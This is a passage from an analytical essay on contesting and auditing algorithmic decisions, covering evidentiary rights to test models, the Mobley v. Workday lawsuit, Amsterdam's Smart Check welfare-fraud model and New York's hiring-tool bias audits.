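*Beyond Explanation* proposes giving people evidentiary rights, which would let them gather evidence about a system before going to court. Someone who received an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the same version of the model and see the scores. This would let her choose which changes to test, instead of relying on whichever counterfactual explanation the company chooses to give.

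In the paper's invented example, Maria is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference. According to a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an applicant rejected by the tutoring company iTutorGroup applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected older applicants, and iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle in 2023. The alleged rule was a simple one based on age, but the same test would work on a neural network.

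The paper supports its proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. The table gives the number of resolved cases in which the people challenging a system won, obtained a substantial settlement or secured a regulator's finding against the other side.

| Quality of the explanation they received | Some access to evidence | No access to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific factors, with weights or thresholds | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
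| General factors only | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with access to evidence nearly always succeeded, however good the explanation was, while those without it nearly always failed. But lawyers rarely take cases they can't prove, and the paper accepts that this selection almost certainly affects the result. The numbers are also small, and the paper gives the number of resolved cases without access as 13 in one place and 11 in another.

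Part of the association may also come from how the cases were coded. One researcher classified every case. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the complainants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim remained general. But a specific claim is more likely to win whether or not the complainants had access. The survey is better evidence that explanations alone rarely win cases than that access to evidence would win many more.

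A right to test also wouldn't reveal the target or the training data, because the applicant would see only scores. A patient could run all 50 tests and get the same results in either of the two hypothetical worlds. The paper says the right is a remedy for individuals and doesn't address systemic harms, though one person's results could prompt a wider investigation.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

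Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who rejects women can invent a reason, or may not know the real one, so questioning him rarely establishes whether he discriminated. Someone who trains a model has to choose a target, inputs and past cases. If the law requires companies to keep records of these choices, an investigator can examine them, retrain the model with a different target and run it on altered applications.

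They also show how an investigator can estimate how much of a disparity comes from each of three sources: the choice of target, the inputs and the training procedure. The rest reflects disadvantages that people had before they applied. Mullainathan and colleagues did something similar when they compared three targets for the health care algorithm.

This argument is compatible with the modest thesis, because most of its evidence comes from the records around the model. It counts against the idea that using an algorithm necessarily makes an injustice harder to trace, but it depends on investigators being able to get those records.

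### What the Workday plaintiffs could obtain

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco, shows how difficult that can be. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and that every company rejected him, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

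The court has partly dealt with the problem of many hands. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the judge held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims, which concern a practice's effects on a group and don't require proof of intent.

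In May 2025 she provisionally let people aged 40 or over pursue their age claims together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. This supports the optimistic view, since a common policy would have been much harder to allege if recruiters at hundreds of companies had read every CV themselves.

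Getting evidence has been harder. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the data from Workday's bias tests. The judge held that the data was confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, and that Workday hadn't waived this protection by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that the results stay confidential.

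The judge also refused the plaintiffs' request for applicant data held by Workday's customers, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports and its documents for the office that monitors federal contractors. The judge thought these records could show what Workday knew about disparities, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. But the standard workforce reports count employees by race, sex and type of job. They leave out age and rejected applicants, so they can't show whether the tools screened out older people.

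In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's reply of 10 November. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and argues that two companies built the three features in dispute and that each customer configures them separately. It also wants to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them.

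Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert couldn't, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. Workday also notes that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because if a feature raised an employer's rejection rate from 80 to 90 per cent, rejected applicants would still describe the same experience. To compare the rates, the plaintiffs would need records of everyone who applied, including those who got interviews.

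These are the company's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to pursue their claims separately, and each would need records from the employers that rejected them.

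## Methods that examine the whole system

The Workday plaintiffs are trying to reconstruct a hiring system from the outside, years after it rejected them. An institution could examine its own system before the system rejects anyone. Several methods could help it produce the kind of structural explanation that Smart and Kasirzadeh propose. Most of the evidence for these methods so far comes from systems simpler than neural networks, but they should also work on neural networks because they mainly examine records, rules and people.

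### Asking affected people what causes what

In 2020, Donald Martin and colleagues proposed that developers use community-based system dynamics when deciding what a model should predict. People with first-hand experience of a problem, such as patients or benefit claimants, work with a facilitator to diagram its causes. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two things it connects rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls when the other rises. The arrows can form loops, which the causal graphs in most fairness research don't allow.

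Claimants at a welfare office might draw this loop, which is an invented example:

investigations →(+) fear of the office →(−) changes reported →(−) errors on file →(+) investigations

The product of the signs is positive, so the loop reinforces itself. Investigations frighten people, who stop reporting changes in their lives, and the resulting errors lead to more investigations. A data scientist who had only the office's files would probably miss this, because the files don't record whether people are afraid.

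The group can then add numbers to the diagram. If claimants add 100 errors a month and staff correct 10 per cent of the errors on file each month, the number of errors settles at 100 / 0.10 = 1,000. If extra investigations raise the correction rate to 11 per cent but fear raises the number of new errors to 120 a month, the total rises to 1,091. If new errors rise only to 105 a month, the total falls to 955.

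The diagram is the same in both cases. It records what the participants believe, so someone still has to find out how many errors fear actually causes.

### Measuring places as well as people

Measurements of social conditions could help with that. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* sets three conditions for calling a variable a social determinant. The variable must have the same value for everyone in the same place or institution. Differences in the value must come largely from social forces, such as how a government distributes money. If the value is an average or total over a group of people, the group's boundary must not have been drawn according to those people's characteristics. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a postcode doesn't, because it is only a label. The racial make-up of a postcode area also qualifies,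 but that of a district on the old redlining maps doesn't, because the mapmakers drew those districts partly by race.

Grouping people only by race and sex can hide large differences. In California, the median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This doesn't show that the areas caused the difference, since people with more money can afford to live in less deprived areas.

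The paper's evidence from an American health system is more telling, because the same screening guideline covered all its patients. White women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than those in rich areas. When a simulation applied the rich areas' screening ages to the poor areas, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The paper doesn't identify the barrier, which could be transport, distance or something else.

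Its theorem concerns a selective college that reserves places for an under-represented minority. (American courts have long forbidden fixed racial quotas, so this is a thought experiment.) Members of the minority are more likely than other applicants to live in a poor region. Within each region, race makes no difference to how well prepared applicants are, but applicants from the rich region tend to score higher. Let η be the minority's share of places divided by its share of applicants, and let there be m minority applicants and k others. The minority's admission rate divided by everyone else's is then

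R = η / [1 + (1 − η) × m/k]

If the minority makes up 20 per cent of applicants and gets 30 per cent of places, η is 1.5 and R is 1.5 / 0.875, or about 1.71. The theorem says that a poor applicant outside the minority needs a higher score than a rich applicant inside it, unless there is some score for which

share of rich region reaching it / share of poor region reaching it ≥ R

A correction based on race can therefore put some poor people at a further disadvantage. The paper also derives a paradox from the inequality. As the regions become more equal, the ratio on the left side shrinks, so the quota becomes more likely to do this harm.

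Meeting the condition doesn't prevent the harm, which weakens the paradox. Suppose the college uses one cut-off for the minority and another for everyone else. The other applicants come more often from the rich region and get fewer places per applicant, so their cut-off is at least as high as the minority's, however unequal the regions are. The theorem gives better support to the claim that a racial quota can overlook poor people than to the claim that quotas do more harm as society improves. It also leaves out discrimination within a region, such as by teachers in the same school, which a quota might help to offset.

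The paper proposes that auditors compare a model's outcomes across levels of deprivation, as they now do across races. They could do this for a neural network without examining its internals, but they would need to know where people live, and many standard datasets in fairness research leave out addresses.

### Looking for missing safeguards

Safety engineers have long had to explain accidents in which every part worked as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats such accidents as failures of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits. They then draw a chart of who can direct whom and what information comes back. For each action on the chart, they ask how it could lead to a loss, for example because someone takes it too late, takes it when they shouldn't or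 doesn't take it at all. Finally, they write scenarios of how that might happen.

Analysts who applied the method to the Dutch childcare benefits would have identified the official's power to reclaim a year's money over a missing signature. They would also have asked who would notice if that power ruined families. They could have done both without knowing the risk model's weights.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried the method on a welfare tool in a Dutch city. They started from the city's algorithm register, a public website that lists the algorithms it uses. The tool, Avola, applies the written rules on eligibility and doesn't learn from data at all. The researchers drew a map of the system, mostly from the register, and asked six people to correct it: two city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from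 civil society organisations.

Their additions and questions helped the researchers build a chain of possible failures. Avola might use an out-of-date address and wrongly find a claimant ineligible. According to the register, a caseworker makes the final decision, but she may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice. If the claimant complains, the complaint goes to the same caseworker. An ombudsman who takes it up can't find out how the city tested the tool, because the register records only that the city carried out two impact assessments. One of these, which staff let the researchers read, describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but if nobody counts them, a recurring error will go unnoticed.

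These scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that the tool had violated anyone's rights. No benefit recipients took part. The ombudsman's staff added least to the map, and one of them said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". The staff wanted to know what happens to a citizen, but the map had only one line for the meeting between citizen and caseworker.

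### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most cities in trying to build a fair model. Reporters from three newsrooms, including MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, investigated the attempt and published their findings in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes their tests of the model, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the history of the project.

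When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. In more than half of their investigations, they find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to make the first selection, and hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

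Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which is much easier to read than a neural network. In its basic form, such a model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Anyone can plot a curve to see how much an input, such as the number of addresses on file, adds to an applicant's risk. The 15 inputs also covered assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

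The table gives the first model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 per cent of the others had the label "worth investigating". When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally can't produce equal results for them on all four measures.

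To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had the label and more to those who didn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. A standard formula for this is

weight = (group's share of records × label's share of records) / share of records with both

Suppose the groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of non-Western applicants and 40 per cent of Western applicants have the label. Non-Western applicants with the label get a weight of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, and Western applicants with the label get 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. After weighting, the label is equally common in both groups.

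That is the right correction if past investigators were harder on non-Western applicants. If those applicants really made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms confused newcomers, the weights hide the difference and nobody improves the forms. The formula gives the same result in both situations, as with the two hospitals whose cost records matched.

In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city then tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The table shows which group had the larger share of wrongly flagged applicants at each stage.

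| Who made the selection | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Not Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations, and the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Investigations probably increased because the model's cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training records had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal between groups harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it because there were few applications.

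The city could read the model's curves throughout, but it couldn't have learned from them that the pilot would wrongly flag more women. Staff learned that by counting outcomes. The reporters did their own counts and found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city hadn't checked, and that reweighting had widened this gap.

### What the clients' council wanted

The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected long before the pilot. The city had been designing Smart Check since 2019 and first presented it to the council in autumn 2021. After hearing the council's comments, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed age. The list of inputs, which is part of a model-level explanation, gave people without technical training something specific to object to.

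The council was not persuaded, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved it, because its members feared another scandal.

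Members wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as the rising cost of living and the duty to document every change in their circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That algorithm would have had a different target. Martin and colleagues' method would have involved the council before the city chose a target.

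In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to Pulitzer Center, he later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". De Koning's team couldn't rule out discrimination but wanted another year to improve the model. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own figures suggested that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

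The public record gives a different impression. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still lists fairer treatment and better selection as advantages, and it gives no results from the pilot. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, presents the project as an example of citizen participation to which the council "provided valuable input".

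Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the council on the grounds that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members of a successor, and former members can't return. The city says this will give other people a turn. The executive must consider the new body's advice but doesn't have to follow it.

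### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried to require some of this evidence. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

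The required measurements are narrow, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores candidates instead, the share that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. Employers have to report this ratio, but it doesn't have to reach 0.8 or any other level. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't help with most of the claims against Workday.

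An impact ratio calculated at the median score can be a poor guide to whom an employer selects. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and 48 per cent of the women and 52 per cent of the men score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it might interview 6 per cent of the women and 14 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.43.

Missing data can have a similar effect. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.69. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for people whose sex or race was missing, they found that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8.

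The rules also don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. This choice could determine whether an audit finds anything, because a vendor and a recruiter can each pass a test even when their combined decisions would fail it.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.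 Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96 per cent of impact ratios were above 0.8. These audits may not be representative, because an employer with worse figures has an obvious reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

Official reviews have since found that the city did little to check compliance. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the state comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, who called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the staff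 phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which could keep the findings from people like the Workday plaintiffs.

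The city has similar trouble keeping track of its own tools. Another state audit, published in August, criticised the city for relying on agencies to report the AI they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual list was the longest yet. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. The study could look beyond selection rates if the city gives its researchers access to employers' records.

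### Getting access and testing a structural claim

Both Dutch investigations depended on officials who chose to cooperate. Amsterdam handed over its code at once, whereas the reporters had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this approach as a template for other audits. The arrangement requires some trust, however, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. A company facing a lawsuit would have much less reason to cooperate.

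Even with full access, checking structural claims takes a lot of work. To test whether non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes because the forms confuse them, Amsterdam could give a clearer form to a randomly chosen half of all applicants and see whether errors fall, and whether they fall more among non-Dutch applicants. It could test its labels by having two caseworkers independently judge the same files with the names removed. It could also investigate a random sample of the applications that the model didn't flag, since otherwise it wouldn't learn what the model missed.

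Model-level explanation would shorten this work by showing where to start. If Smart Check's curves showed that the number of past addresses led to many of the wrongful flags for women, the city could ask why women in its files had moved more often, and whether moving was related to mistakes. It could then drop that input and count the wrongful flags again. With a neural network, finding the input responsible would be harder and the answer less certain, but testing the forms, the labels and the unflagged applications would take the same work.
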